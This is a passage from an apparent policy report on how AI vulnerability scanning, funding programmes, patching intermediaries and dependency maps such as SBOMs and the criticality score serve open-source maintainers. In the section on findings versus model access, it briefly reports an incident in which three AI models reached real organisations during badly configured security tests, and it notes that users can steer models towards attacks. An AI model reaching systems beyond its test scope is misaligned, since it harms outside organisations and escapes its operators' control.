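Other schemes let maintainers run a model themselves. Anthropic's Claude for Open Source programme gives them six months of Claude Max, its most generous subscription for individuals, for free, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic launches Claude Security beta for codebase vulnerability scanning*. The subscription can help with all of a maintainer's work, including reviewing other people's contributions and writing tests. It does not lift the safeguards on risky security work, so a maintainer who wants to prove that a reported flaw is exploitable may also have to apply for Defense Access. After six months, maintainers have to find the money to pay for the subscription or stop using it, which is the problem Zemlin wanted to avoid.

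Anthropic opened its scanning product Claude Code Security to business customers as a research preview in February 2026, and maintainers could also apply for access (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Launches "Claude Code Security"*, 2026).

OpenAI verifies defenders through its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme and gives them more capable or less restricted models as its trust in them grows. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026) includes maintainers among the defenders the company wants to reach, along with non-profits and small teams that lack round-the-clock security staff.

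OpenAI's first list of 17 participating organisations included no open-source foundation or volunteer project. Eight were banks or investment firms, and most of the others sold security products, computing or cloud services. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for using its models, and gave the first of these to Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. These companies' work can help maintainers, but the maintainers do not control the credits. OpenAI later backed Patch the Planet, which pairs open-source projects with outside help.

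Apache's arrangement comes closer to what Zemlin described. The foundation's staff and volunteers ran the model on donated capacity and sent sensitive findings privately to the committee responsible for the code. The committee decided what each finding meant and when to fix the problem. Apache now plans to let projects start their own scans, within a budget that the foundation manages.

### Receiving findings and receiving a model

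For an AI company worried about misuse, sending out findings is safer than giving people direct access to its model. In August, Anthropic argued that the greatest risk comes from a user who can prompt a model directly and steer it towards an attack. Someone who receives only a patch or an alert cannot do that. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) linked the policy of sharing findings to an incident Anthropic disclosed in July, in which three of its models reached real organisations during badly configured security tests.

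A maintainer who would fail Ee and Kraprayoon's minimum standard for using a powerful model can still receive a report about their code, which largely answers the objection that volunteers are harder to vet than companies.

Some danger remains, because a bundle of unrepaired flaws, each with a script that triggers it, would be valuable to a thief. Attackers already target maintainers' accounts and other means of releasing software. The Atlantic Council cites the Shai-Hulud attacks of September 2025 and the Miasma attacks of June 2026, in which malicious packages copied themselves through the services developers use to publish code. Neither depended on flaws in particular packages. A company that sends bundles of flaws to volunteers should therefore care how they secure their email, even if it never gives them an AI model.

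Maintainers who have the model, and not just its findings, can ask why it flagged something, correct a wrong assumption and run it again after a repair. They can also use it to review reports from other people. Apache expects this to be the most immediately useful addition to its scanning service, and a findings-only scheme doesn't help with it. Having the model also lets maintainers decide when the work arrives. Stenberg received curl's 45 reports in one email and spread them out over several days to soften the effect on his team.

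But running a scan takes time, some skill and a computing budget. A maintainer who has an hour a week would probably get more from one checked report than from a free subscription, while a project with a security team can use both.

### Money and credits

Donors have also funded people and organisations that support maintainers. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the $12.5 million announced in March 2026 to help maintainers sort and repair the growing number of reported flaws. Alpha-Omega, which funds security work in important projects, manages the money with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Both are connected with the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's $4 million followed with the launch of Glasswing.

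| Announced in 2026 | Amount | Form | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, by seven donors | $12.5 million | Grants | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF |
| April, by Anthropic | $2.5 million | Donation | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF |
| April, by Anthropic | $1.5 million | Donation | Apache Software Foundation |
| April, by OpenAI | $10 million | Credits | Teams that find and repair flaws in open source and critical infrastructure |
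| August, by Anthropic | $35 million | Credits | Organisations helping open-source maintainers secure their software |

The cash comes to $16.5 million and the credits to $45 million, excluding the up to $100 million in credits that Anthropic offered to all Glasswing participants. Credits probably cost the AI companies less than their face value, and a project can spend them only on AI. The Next Web pointed out the limit of Anthropic's August fund, writing that "Credits are not maintainers". They help projects that already have people to use them.

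If we assume, for illustration, that an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the cash would pay for about 80 engineers for one year. By 2 November, Anthropic alone had disclosed flaws to 680 open-source projects.

### Projects that do not apply

OSS Scanner is for projects that already keep up with serious reports, and Anthropic acknowledges that reports overwhelm many others. KIberblick concludes that the scheme helps the projects that need it least, and names PostgreSQL, OpenSSL and curl as examples of projects that can keep up. A library that two people maintain in the evenings stays on the slower route and waits for Anthropic's reviewers, however many other projects depend on it.

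The first participants fit this description reasonably well. Two days after the launch, nine projects had enrolled, including Bitcoin Core, the package installer Homebrew and NSS, an encryption library that Mozilla develops for Firefox.

Anthropic's restriction still makes sense for this service. Sending dozens of unchecked reports to two tired volunteers would add to their work and might bury the one report that mattered. With no deadline and nobody following up, a real flaw could stay in the pile indefinitely. The slower route suits such a project better, provided a reviewer gets to its code.

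Most of the other schemes also look for some sign of capacity. OpenAI wants grant applicants with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws. Apache's committees had to write threat models to get the full benefit of its scans. Anthropic looks at how often developers update a project, which could count against an old library that works well and rarely changes. Each requirement is reasonable, but the same small projects are likely to miss out each time.

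AI companies could also use the information they collect from applicants to find projects that need help. Among important projects, a company should send unchecked reports to those that are well staffed and offer money or an engineer to those that are not. The Atlantic Council suggests building on data such as OpenSSF's Scorecard, which records whether a project uses automated security tools and whether its maintainers come from more than one organisation. A low score would be a reason to offer help.

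Maintainers can use defensive AI more easily if they belong to a foundation. A central team obtained Mythos 5, set up the scans and negotiated with Anthropic for Apache's small committees. The two people with the library may have no such team, and would need someone to check the findings and draft the repairs before a free scan was of much use to them.

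## The case for fixing code on maintainers' behalf

Volunteers do much of the work on FFmpeg, an open-source program that browsers, streaming services and phone apps use to play, record and convert video and sound. In 2025 Google's AI bug-finding system, Big Sleep, found a flaw in the code that lets FFmpeg play video from a 1995 computer game. Google reported it with the usual 90-day deadline and without a patch. FFmpeg's developers fixed the flaw but complained on social media that a trillion-dollar company was using AI to make unpaid work for hobbyists. They called the report "CVE slop" and said Google should send patches or money with its findings.

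Google's defenders replied that the flaw was real. FFmpeg detects a file's format itself, so an attacker could pass off a malicious file in the old format as an ordinary video, even to someone who had never heard of the game. They also thought a free, private report was better than silence. Both sides had a case, and neither disputed that somebody had to write the fix.

People who favour intermediaries conclude that whoever searches code for flaws should also supply the fixes, so they would give the strongest models to teams that can find and fix flaws. Guidance for researchers has also moved towards including fixes with reports. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) advise anyone reporting a flaw to include proof that it exists, tests to stop it coming back and, wherever possible, a proposed patch. They suggest that maintainers consider requiring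 a patch.

### What a specialist team adds

Trail of Bits, an American security firm, works on open-source projects with OpenAI's money and models. In *Introducing Patch the Planet*, it argues that AI has made finding flaws the easy part of security work. The hard part is now confirming a flaw, judging its severity, writing a patch that a maintainer will accept and coordinating disclosure. A security firm does this work every week, while a volunteer may do it a few times a year.

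A team that works on many projects can also use methods that would make little sense for a single project. Trail of Bits built a system that reads old CVEs, extracts the pattern behind each mistake and searches other projects for the same pattern. AI agents discard duplicates and likely false alarms before an engineer checks the rest. The firm also ran several encryption libraries on the same inputs and looked for differing outputs, since libraries that follow the same standard should produce the same results. This exposed a fault in pyca/cryptography, a widely used Python library.

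A few dozen engineers are also easier to vet than thousands of volunteers, but OSS Scanner avoids the need to vet volunteers by sending them findings without giving them the model. The case for intermediaries therefore depends mainly on whether their checking and patching gets more flaws repaired.

### Patch the Planet

OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched their joint programme on 22 June 2026. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how it works:

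1. Security engineers ask the maintainers where they want help and which parts of the code have had little attention.
2. The engineers search the code with OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work.
3. An engineer reproduces each finding, checks it against the project's documentation and threat model, removes duplicates and reassesses its severity.
4. The engineers write patches and tests in the way the project prefers, and submit them.
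5. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws.

Most of the filtering happens in the third step. Trail of Bits found that models with no guidance tended to rate everything as critical. The pyca/cryptography maintainers' security documentation cut false alarms sharply, so the outside experts still depended on what maintainers had written.

In the first week, Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects, including curl and Python. It submitted 64 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), and maintainers merged 37 patches. It also filed 51 public issues, 19 of which were soon closed with a fix. These figures leave out most of the flaws it reported privately. They also include work not tied to a particular flaw, such as new tests and a clearer message for administrators of PyPI, Python's package registry, so the number of merged patches is not the number of vulnerabilities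 fixed.

The programme has since grown a good deal. By early November, Trail of Bits counted 72 codebases under review and 2,055 issues, all reported. Its engineers had written 679 patches, of which maintainers had merged 472 and the other 207 were still open. The acceptance rate of about 70% is good, although the count has no category for rejected patches.

The other 1,376 issues, two-thirds of the total, were still waiting for a patch. Maintainers may have repaired some of these themselves, but even a programme set up to provide patches has mostly delivered reports. One participant welcomed "hundreds of actionable bug reports", many with proposed fixes. Hundreds of reports, even accurate ones, would be a lot of work for a project with two volunteers.

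The programme offers each selected project one engineer for a week, along with six months of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro. A week is enough to find many flaws, but it may not be enough to release fixes for all of them.

Some maintainers need less help than this. Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, and the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. That supports Stenberg's view that writing the repair is usually the quick part. Other maintainers valued the patches they were sent. One said theirs worked after minor changes, and another was glad to hand the checking and the patches to an experienced cryptography reviewer. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so they are better evidence that patches can help than of how often they do.

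### The MDASH pilot

MDASH is Microsoft's codename for a scanning system that coordinates more than 100 specialised AI agents running on several models. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reported in May that the system had helped researchers find 16 flaws in Windows, which Microsoft could repair itself. Microsoft later tried the system on other people's code in a pilot with its subsidiary GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects.

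The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 describes a trial by Microsoft and GitHub in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out how to fix it, spending about two days on each project. The maintainers received a private report only after these steps were complete.

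The six projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty, whose software gets more than 20 billion downloads a month. Wolf and Cochran write that the team cut thousands of raw findings to 99 reports. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, before any repair began. At half an hour each, 2,000 raw findings would take 1,000 hours to read, or about six months of full-time work. The 99 reports would take about 50 hours, shared among the six projects.

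By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes were in an official release, so most had not reached users.

All six projects came from the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, which provides training and expertise as well as money. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* announced another $5.5 million in Microsoft Azure cloud credits and funding for the fund. The maintainers it has trained are probably better prepared than most to handle security reports, so a wider rollout might get a smaller share of flaws fixed.

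Microsoft has also used MDASH on Linux. Fifty-nine reports to the maintainers of the kernel, the core of the operating system, led to 33 CVEs and 38 merged fixes (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*). The researchers also built eight working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

| Work, with date of count | Reported to maintainers | Repaired | Share |
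|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the Planet, early November 2026 | 2,055 issues | 472 merged patches | 23% |
| MDASH pilot, 15 November 2026 | 99 flaws | 55 fixed | 56% |
| MDASH on Linux, 11 November 2026 | 59 bugs | 38 merged fixes | 64% |

The smaller batches have the higher shares, as one would expect if maintainers' time is the limit. But the projects differ too much for a firm comparison. Many Linux developers are paid to work on it, and the three programmes counted slightly different things. A Netty maintainer explained the gap most simply, saying that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends on maintainers' limited time.

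Intermediaries can also duplicate each other's reports. OpenAI said in June that it had found hundreds of issues in the Linux kernel and built 24 attacks of the same general kind as Microsoft's eight. If both companies report the same flaw, they create the duplicates that intermediaries promise to remove.

### Akrites and the money behind it

Several organisations have tried to solve this by putting one body between the searchers and the maintainers. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Poireault (2026) counted at least five such projects announced within two months. The need is clear from OpenSSL, whose team told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to about 70.

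The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites on 25 June. Its founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Citi, JPMorganChase and Vodafone. They share a response team that receives reports about open-source code, removes duplicates, checks the remaining reports, prepares patches and coordinates disclosure. Francis Perron (2026), who directs the team, wrote in *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, a message to a security mailing list, that by default Akrites would have a patch ready before it disclosed anything, and would try to involve maintainers early in writing it.

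To support this work, each Akrites member must lend between one and ten engineers and pay a fee in one of three tiers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. With about 20 founding members, that would provide 20 to 200 engineers. Christopher Robinson, Akrites' chief technology officer and a co-author of the guide for maintainers, said Akrites had received thousands of reports within two months, about 30% of them duplicates. The platform was due to start taking automated reports in September.

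Finished fixes go back to the original project, on terms the maintainers set. The Linux Foundation also says that Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" for a critical package with no active maintainer. Some developers feared Akrites would use this power to overrule projects it considered slow. David Wheeler (2026), who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied on the same mailing list that the power applies only to packages with no active maintainer.

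It is less clear who gets a fix first. The foundation has promised to help critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can strike, and SecurityWeek quotes it as saying that success "will be measured in patch deployment, not publication". That could mean helping operators install a published patch quickly, or giving them a copy before publication. Pat Opet, the head of security at JPMorganChase, wants a way to get fixes onto real systems before attackers can exploit a disclosure. In any case, an engineer on loan from a bank would know about a flaw before the bank's competitors did.

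Alpha-Omega, which provides Akrites' seed funding, instead makes grants to open-source projects and the organisations that support them. Some recipients, such as the Python Software Foundation, have used the money to employ security engineers. Because the grants pay for work inside the open-source organisations, the results are available to everyone and no member gets a private copy first.

### Athena and Lightwell

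Chainguard's Athena coalition, which grew out of the banks' request for help, started in mid-June with more than two dozen organisations. Founding members include JPMorganChase, BNY, Cisco, Cloudflare and Docker. Members pool the flaws they find, and the coalition repairs them under embargo, Help Net Security reported in *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said at the launch that the coalition had processed more than 20,000 findings and produced 2,000 patches for 500 projects. He expected the first coordinated disclosures in about a month.

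SecurityWeek reports that some Athena members contribute patches and others contribute ways of blocking an attack until a patch is available upstream. According to Particle News, Chainguard also delivers private, repaired builds of the affected software through its commercial library service before disclosure. Chainguard promises that findings submitted to the coalition will lead to a "durable upstream fix". It also describes Akrites as the maintainer of last resort for abandoned packages, so the two bodies seem to intend to divide the work.

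IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell in May and committed $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to it. It is a commercial service for companies that run older versions of open-source packages and can't easily upgrade. Red Hat has spent two decades backporting fixes for its Linux customers. Lightwell extends this work to the packages that developers build into applications, beginning with Java.

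Red Hat's chief technology officer, Chris Wright, says that Lightwell's members share the flaws they find and receive patches before public disclosure. Each patch is signed and comes with a software bill of materials and a machine-readable security advisory. According to Cyber Magazine (2026), members can also inspect the source code to check a fix. Wright also promises an "upstream-always mandate", under which Red Hat submits every fix to the original project.

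| | Who pays | Who gets the patch first | Does it go upstream? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Members, through fees and engineers, with seed money from Alpha-Omega | Maintainers, by default; infrastructure operators may get early help | Yes, on maintainers' terms |
| Athena | Chainguard and members, who contribute findings, patches and protection | Coalition members and Chainguard's customers | Promised |
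| Lightwell | IBM, Red Hat and paying customers | Members | Red Hat submits every fix |

### OSERA and Gold Eagle

Seven large financial institutions have announced their intent to form the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) with FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for finance, according to a July newsletter from the foundation. The institutions would presumably pay, and they would have good reason to want their own systems patched first. FINOS exists to develop open-source software that financial companies share, so fixes would probably go upstream, though this isn't guaranteed.

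The White House launched Gold Eagle, the US government's version, in July as a coordinated system to receive and patch flaws. It uses existing federal powers and resources, so taxpayers cover the government's share. Poireault reports that it should become a clearinghouse for open-source software and American critical infrastructure companies. The cybersecurity agency CISA, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private companies are expected to take part. Red Hat hopes Lightwell will do much of the practical work.

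The White House's description leaves open whether maintainers or infrastructure companies would hear about a flaw first. Maintainers outside the United States may hesitate to use a clearinghouse in which the American military takes part. They have some reason to hesitate, because the WannaCry attack spread with a tool that the National Security Agency had built to exploit a Windows flaw and then lost. A promise to tell maintainers about every flaw within a fixed time would reassure them more than a promise to patch quickly.

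### Do private patches leave everyone else exposed?

Members of Lightwell or Athena can be protected while a hospital running the same library is not. The hospital was exposed before the members found the flaw, but patching the members early can increase the danger, because each additional organisation with a copy of the patch is another place it could leak from. Attackers could work out the flaw from a stolen patch just as they can from a published one. Lightwell's members need the source code to check a fix, but it also shows them exactly which lines were wrong.

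Open-source projects have long given Linux distributions private notice of serious flaws through a closed mailing list, shortly before publishing them, so that packagers can prepare updates. The distributions then give the updates to all their users, many of whom pay nothing. Perron says that Akrites wants to use existing channels like this. Lightwell and Chainguard, by contrast, sell early protection, so they have a commercial reason not to shorten the period in which only their customers have it.

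Red Hat's own terms address part of this objection, because every fix goes back to the project and so nobody has to pay for it forever. But the mandate Wright describes sets no deadline. The public is much better off if a fix reaches maintainers on the same day as customers than after a month of private use. Lorenc's estimate for Athena's first disclosures implied a delay of about a month, as long as the whole period Project Zero will allow for most flaws from 2028.

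Jonathan Corbet, a long-standing writer on Linux, argued on social media that flaws found by AI are not really secret, and that embargoes might simply delay the fixes. Robinson's figure for duplicates supports this. If 30% of the reports sent to Akrites repeat others, separate searchers are often finding the same flaws, and some searchers will be criminals. A reply to his post suggested that access to a strong model would matter less once people had dealt with the easy flaws. Secrecy may therefore be worth more for flaws that need rare skill to find, while a short embargo is safer for ones that are easy to find.

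The other half of the objection is that private patches create different versions of the same program. Red Hat agrees, and Wright explains that a company that writes its own backport ends up with a permanent private fork, which it must adapt after every later update. In the Linux Foundation's announcement of Akrites, Lorenc also warned about fragmented patches and forks. Both executives sell a remedy, but their description of the problem is sound.

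Sending a fix upstream works only if the maintainers accept it. Nearly a third of the patches written under Patch the Planet were still open in November, even though the people who wrote them had worked directly with the maintainers. If a maintainer repairs a flaw differently, Red Hat has to replace its patch or carry its own version. Fixes for the older releases that Lightwell's customers use are even harder to send upstream, because a volunteer project may have stopped supporting those releases. Red Hat then has to keep the backport in its own copy. The companies with a reason to pay for these backports are the ones that can't upgrade to the newest version.

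Early private patches can also reach customers before the code's maintainers have reviewed them. Mierczuk and colleagues found that AI-written patches for difficult flaws need supervision by engineers who know the code. Red Hat has such engineers for many packages, and it reviews what the AI produces. For the rest, the maintainers may be the first reviewers who know the code well.

AI companies have some influence over these intermediaries, which want their models. Anthropic or OpenAI could require a team with early access to send each confirmed flaw and any patch to the maintainers no later than to paying customers. They could also ask for the dates when members received a patch for each flaw, when the maintainers did, and when a repaired version became public. Akrites has said it wants to be judged on deployment, and those dates would show whether users outside the membership were getting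 the fix as well.

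## Can dependency maps find the code that matters?

Anyone who wants to help maintainers, or to fix code on their behalf, has to choose among millions of open-source packages, usually using a dependency map. With a good map, an AI company could find a library used in thousands of products, even if few people outside the software industry have heard of it.

### From one list of components to a ranking

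Many maps start from SBOMs, which are machine-readable lists of components. A software company usually makes one by running a tool over its source code, its build process or the finished program. The tool records each component and which other components depend on it. The SBOM for the bank's payment product might show that the product contains a reporting tool, which in turn contains libcurl. The reporting tool is a direct dependency, because the vendor's developers chose it. libcurl is a transitive dependency, and the developers may not know it is there.

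A bank that holds SBOMs for all its products can search them for libcurl on the day someone publishes a flaw in it. Ranking components across many organisations takes more work, because somebody has to pool the lists, match entries that refer to the same package under different names, and count how often each package appears.

The number of users a dependency map finds depends on the counting method. Suppose a bank's product uses libcurl directly, a hospital's records system gets it through another component, and a water company's billing program contains a few hundred lines that a programmer copied from it. A count of direct dependencies finds only the bank. Adding transitive dependencies finds the hospital too, but still misses the water company. If the bank has forty programs that use libcurl, a count of programs will make it look as important as forty hospitals with one such program each.

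Package registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, are another starting point. Each package declares which others it needs, so anyone can map the public packages without asking a vendor for an SBOM. The map doesn't show which banks and hospitals run the packages.

### What an SBOM records

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, set out the basic contents of a software bill of materials in July 2021. Its document, *The Minimum Elements*, has seven data fields. The American cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner agencies, from countries including Germany, India and Japan, replaced it on 29 July 2026. The new version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, keeps the original seven fields in some form and adds ten more.

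| 2021 field | 2026 field | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Component Producer | Who created the component |
| Component Name | Component Name | The name its producer gave it |
| Version | Component Version | Which release it is |
| Other Unique Identifiers | Component Identifiers | Codes for looking it up in databases |
| Dependency Relationship | Component Dependency Relationship | Which component needs which |
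| Author of SBOM Data | SBOM Author | Who made the list |
| Timestamp | SBOM Timestamp | When the author last changed the list |
| None | Component Hash Value; Component Hash Algorithm | A digital fingerprint of the component and the method behind it |
| None | Component License | The terms of use |
| None | SBOM Author Signature | Evidence of who signed the list and that nobody has altered it since |
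| None | SBOM Generation Context | Whether the author made the list before, during or after the build |
| None | SBOM Version; SBOM Data Format Name; SBOM Data Format Version | Which edition of the list this is, and its file format |
| None | SBOM Tool Name; SBOM Tool Version | The software that made the list |

CISA dropped the word "supplier" because it was ambiguous, especially where distributors were involved. For the copy of curl on the bank's Linux servers, "supplier" might have meant the curl project or Red Hat. The producer is the entity that created the component. For open-source software, CISA tells authors to name the original project or the organisation that maintains it, or to mark the component's provenance as unknown if they can find neither.

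This is an improvement, and CISA expects the field to help people find a contact for security problems. An entry for curl leads to a project with a working security team, but a small package's producer may be listed only as a project title or an account name. None of the 17 fields records who can publish a new version today, how many such people there are, or whether they still reply to messages, so an abandoned library can have as complete an entry as a thriving one.

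### US policy on SBOMs

A White House budget office memorandum of 23 January 2026 lets US agencies write contracts that require software producers to supply a current SBOM on request. It does not oblige agencies to do so, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, wrote in 2025 that federal policy and industry had advanced SBOMs from a pilot idea into a functional requirement, but that is now too strong for federal suppliers. Techzine's *When is an SBOM not an SBOM* also describes the US government as having relaxed its earlier suggestions that firms adopt SBOMs.

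CISA's July document adds no obligation of its own, and describes itself as refining how organisations make and request the lists. It tells them to ask for SBOMs that meet the new standard. A buyer with little bargaining power can ask and get nothing. (The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is firmer, since manufacturers must include an SBOM in their technical documentation.)

An agency that uses the new contract terms can search for libcurl in its own systems. But CISA's document does not cover storage or data management, so a national ranking would need someone to gather the lists from thousands of organisations, many of which have never requested any.

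### The three censuses

Researchers have tried to get round this problem by using existing datasets. The Linux Foundation has backed three such studies, which it calls censuses.

The first, in 2015, came out of the foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative, which was a response to Heartbleed. David Wheeler and Samir Khakimov, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, examined packages in the Debian distribution of Linux. They judged popularity from reports that some Debian users volunteer about what they have installed, and added points for signs of risk such as past vulnerabilities, exposure to the network and a shortage of recent contributors. They produced a list of projects that might need investment in security. The list covered one Linux distribution, whose volunteers were unlikely to use the same software as a typical bank or hospital, and it left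 out most of the libraries that companies build into their own applications.

The second census, published in March 2022 with researchers at Harvard, covered those libraries. Frank Nagle and his colleagues obtained anonymised results from Snyk, Synopsys and FOSSA, three companies that scan their customers' software for open-source components. The results included more than half a million observations of packages in applications at thousands of companies. The researchers standardised each scanning company's figures before combining them. They ranked npm packages separately because JavaScript developers split code into very small packages, which would otherwise fill the top places. They also published separate lists for direct use and for direct and transitive use together.

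One finding was that the same package had different names in different sources, which made the counting harder. Another was that companies keep using old packages long after better replacements exist. The most relevant finding here was that 136 developers had written more than 80% of the lines of code added to the top 50 packages outside npm.

The third census, in December 2024, was much larger, with more than 12 million sightings at over 10,000 companies. It used 2023 data from the same three companies and Sonatype. Packages for particular cloud services had become more popular, and so had components written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Some companies were still moving from Python 2 to Python 3, which came out in 2008.

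Nagle and colleagues also looked at who had written the changes to the top non-npm projects during 2023. In 17% of the projects, a single developer accounted for more than 80% of the commits (the saved changes to the code). **In 40% of them, one or two developers did.**

Commits are an imperfect measure of maintenance, because a person who reviews other people's changes may write few of their own. Even so, these figures are the best evidence that widely used projects often have few maintainers. An AI company that offered help only to projects with a proper security team could miss a large share of the most widely used libraries.

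The later censuses have gaps too. Their data come from companies that pay for scanning tools, so a town's water utility is probably absent. The studies also leave out operating systems and most firmware (the software inside devices such as infusion pumps). The scanners detect packages from registries more reliably than C code that a vendor has bundled by hand, so the ranking is probably least reliable for libraries like curl and OpenSSL.

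### How the criticality score works

The censuses appear every few years, whereas the criticality score gives a ranking that anyone can recompute at any time. Google and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) introduced the score in 2020, according to Phoronix's *Open Source Security Foundation's Criticality Score 2.0 Debuts*. Anthropic's OSS Scanner uses the score as a factor in selecting projects. OpenSSF (2022) presented the score and the second census as two ways to identify the projects that are critical for most people.

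Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, devised the formula in OpenSSF's *Criticality Score*:

**C = (1 / Σα) × Σ [ α × log(1 + S) / log(1 + max(S, T)) ]**

S is a project's value on one signal, such as its number of contributors. T is the threshold at which a project gets the maximum score on that signal, and α is the signal's weight. The fraction in the middle runs from 0 to 1. The formula multiplies it by the weight, adds up the results for all ten signals and divides by the sum of the weights. The logarithms limit the advantage of very large projects, so going from 20 contributors to 200 adds about as much as going from 200 to 2,000.

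The ten weights add up to 8.5, including a weight of −1 for the time since the last update. With these settings, Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers, scores 0.99107.

The `dependents_count` signal measures dependents indirectly, by counting how often commit messages on GitHub mention the project. Developers often mention a project when they move to a newer version of it. OpenSSF calls the method "hack-ish", but it covers C and C++ projects, whose dependencies are often missing from registries.

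### Two projects with the same number of dependents

Two hypothetical projects are each ten years old and have 50,000 mentions each in commit messages. Two people maintain the first, and 200 people from ten organisations contribute to the second. The other figures are plausible for projects of those sizes.

| Signal | Weight | Threshold | Two contributors: value | Points | 200 contributors: value | Points |
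|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months since creation | 1 | 120 | 120 | 1.00 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Months since last update | −1 | 120 | 2 | −0.23 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 2 | 0.26 | 200 | 1.25 |
| Contributors' organisations | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.29 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Commits a week, over the last year | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.44 |
| Releases in the last year | 0.5 | 26 | 1 | 0.11 | 12 | 0.39 |
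| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 3 | 0.08 | 150 | 0.29 |
| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.11 | 300 | 0.34 |
| Comments per issue in 90 days | 1 | 15 | 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Dependents (commit mentions) | 2 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 1.65 | 50,000 | 1.65 |
| **Total before rounding** | **8.5** | | | **3.61** | | **6.85** |
| **Score (total ÷ 8.5)** | | | | **0.42** | | **0.81** |

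The smaller project gets about half the score of the larger one, even though the same number of projects depend on each. The contributor count accounts for 0.12 of the gap, and most of the rest comes from signs of activity that a two-person project can hardly match.

More dependents would not close the gap. Even with 500,000 mentions, enough to score the maximum for that measure, the two-person project would reach only 0.47, while the larger project would score 0.61 with no mentions.

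OpenSSF treats many contributors as a sign that a project is important, and assumes that people are less likely to rely on a project with no recent commits. Both assumptions may well hold on average, because popular software attracts contributors. They matter less once a project's dependents have been counted, and they fail for the libraries that worry defenders most, which are old, stable and used in nearly all software.

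In the first census, a shortage of contributors counted as a warning, but in the criticality score it makes a project count as less important. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index*, which uses the score to choose projects for a public dashboard, says that identifying critical projects helps to highlight the risks of unmaintained or under-resourced ones, but the formula gives such projects lower scores.

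An AI company could easily correct this fault, because the tool accepts other weights. It could rank projects by dependents and show the number of active contributors in a separate column. Projects with many dependents and few active contributors, which a single combined score hides, would be candidates for an engineer or a grant.

Changing the weights can also make things worse. A GitHub user, nathannaveen (2023), posted settings that raise the weight of commit frequency from 1 to 10, which would favour busy projects even more. That file also handles the time since the last update differently from the published table, using a positive weight and giving more credit for a recent update. With that change and otherwise normal weights, the divisor would be 10.5, so scores from different versions are not comparable, although the two invented projects would stay in the same order. The Linux Foundation's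 worked example divides by 9.5 by mistake, and its sample project should score 0.94, not 0.841.

### Lists that leave out projects

OpenSSF publishes a list of critical projects with their scores, but only for code on GitHub. An AI company that used the raw list could therefore overlook important projects developed elsewhere, such as GNOME. The Linux Foundation's dashboard is due to cover the top 10,000 projects by score and every project the foundation hosts. The foundation's staff remove copies, such as mirrors of the Linux kernel, by hand.

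OpenSSF uses a different ranking for its Scorecard tool, which checks projects' security practices. Each week the tool scans the million most critical projects, which OpenSSF chooses by their direct dependencies. Staffing doesn't affect the ranking, so a two-person library can be included. But a million projects is far more than anyone could help, and a component that other packages mostly pull in indirectly may rank too low.

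Both rankings favour widely used software. OpenSSF pointed out in 2022 that many users also rely on niche projects with small user bases. A library for equipment that controls electrical substations might have only thirty users, all of them power companies, and would rank below thousands of web design libraries. Owners have better information here than any public map, because they know which systems would cause the most harm if they stopped. They could tell an AI company which obscure components those systems contain without receiving the AI model itself.

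### What the lists of components leave out

The 2021 minimum elements for an SBOM included only top-level dependencies, since the tools of the time could do little more. The 2026 version includes every component, with transitive dependencies at any depth, and CISA sets no minimum depth. Older SBOMs may still list only the first layer.

Copied code is harder to map because no registry records when a developer pastes a function from another project. CISA advises SBOM authors to list the copied code as a dependency, as if it were a named local copy. They can do this only if they know the code was copied, and the programmer who pasted it may have left years ago. Tools that compare code with a library of known projects can find some copies, but are less likely to recognise one that programmers have since edited.

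SBOM authors may also withhold information. CISA now asks them to state whether they don't know a missing item or deliberately left it out. Buyers may treat an SBOM without essential component data as incomplete, but a buyer with no other supplier will probably accept it anyway.

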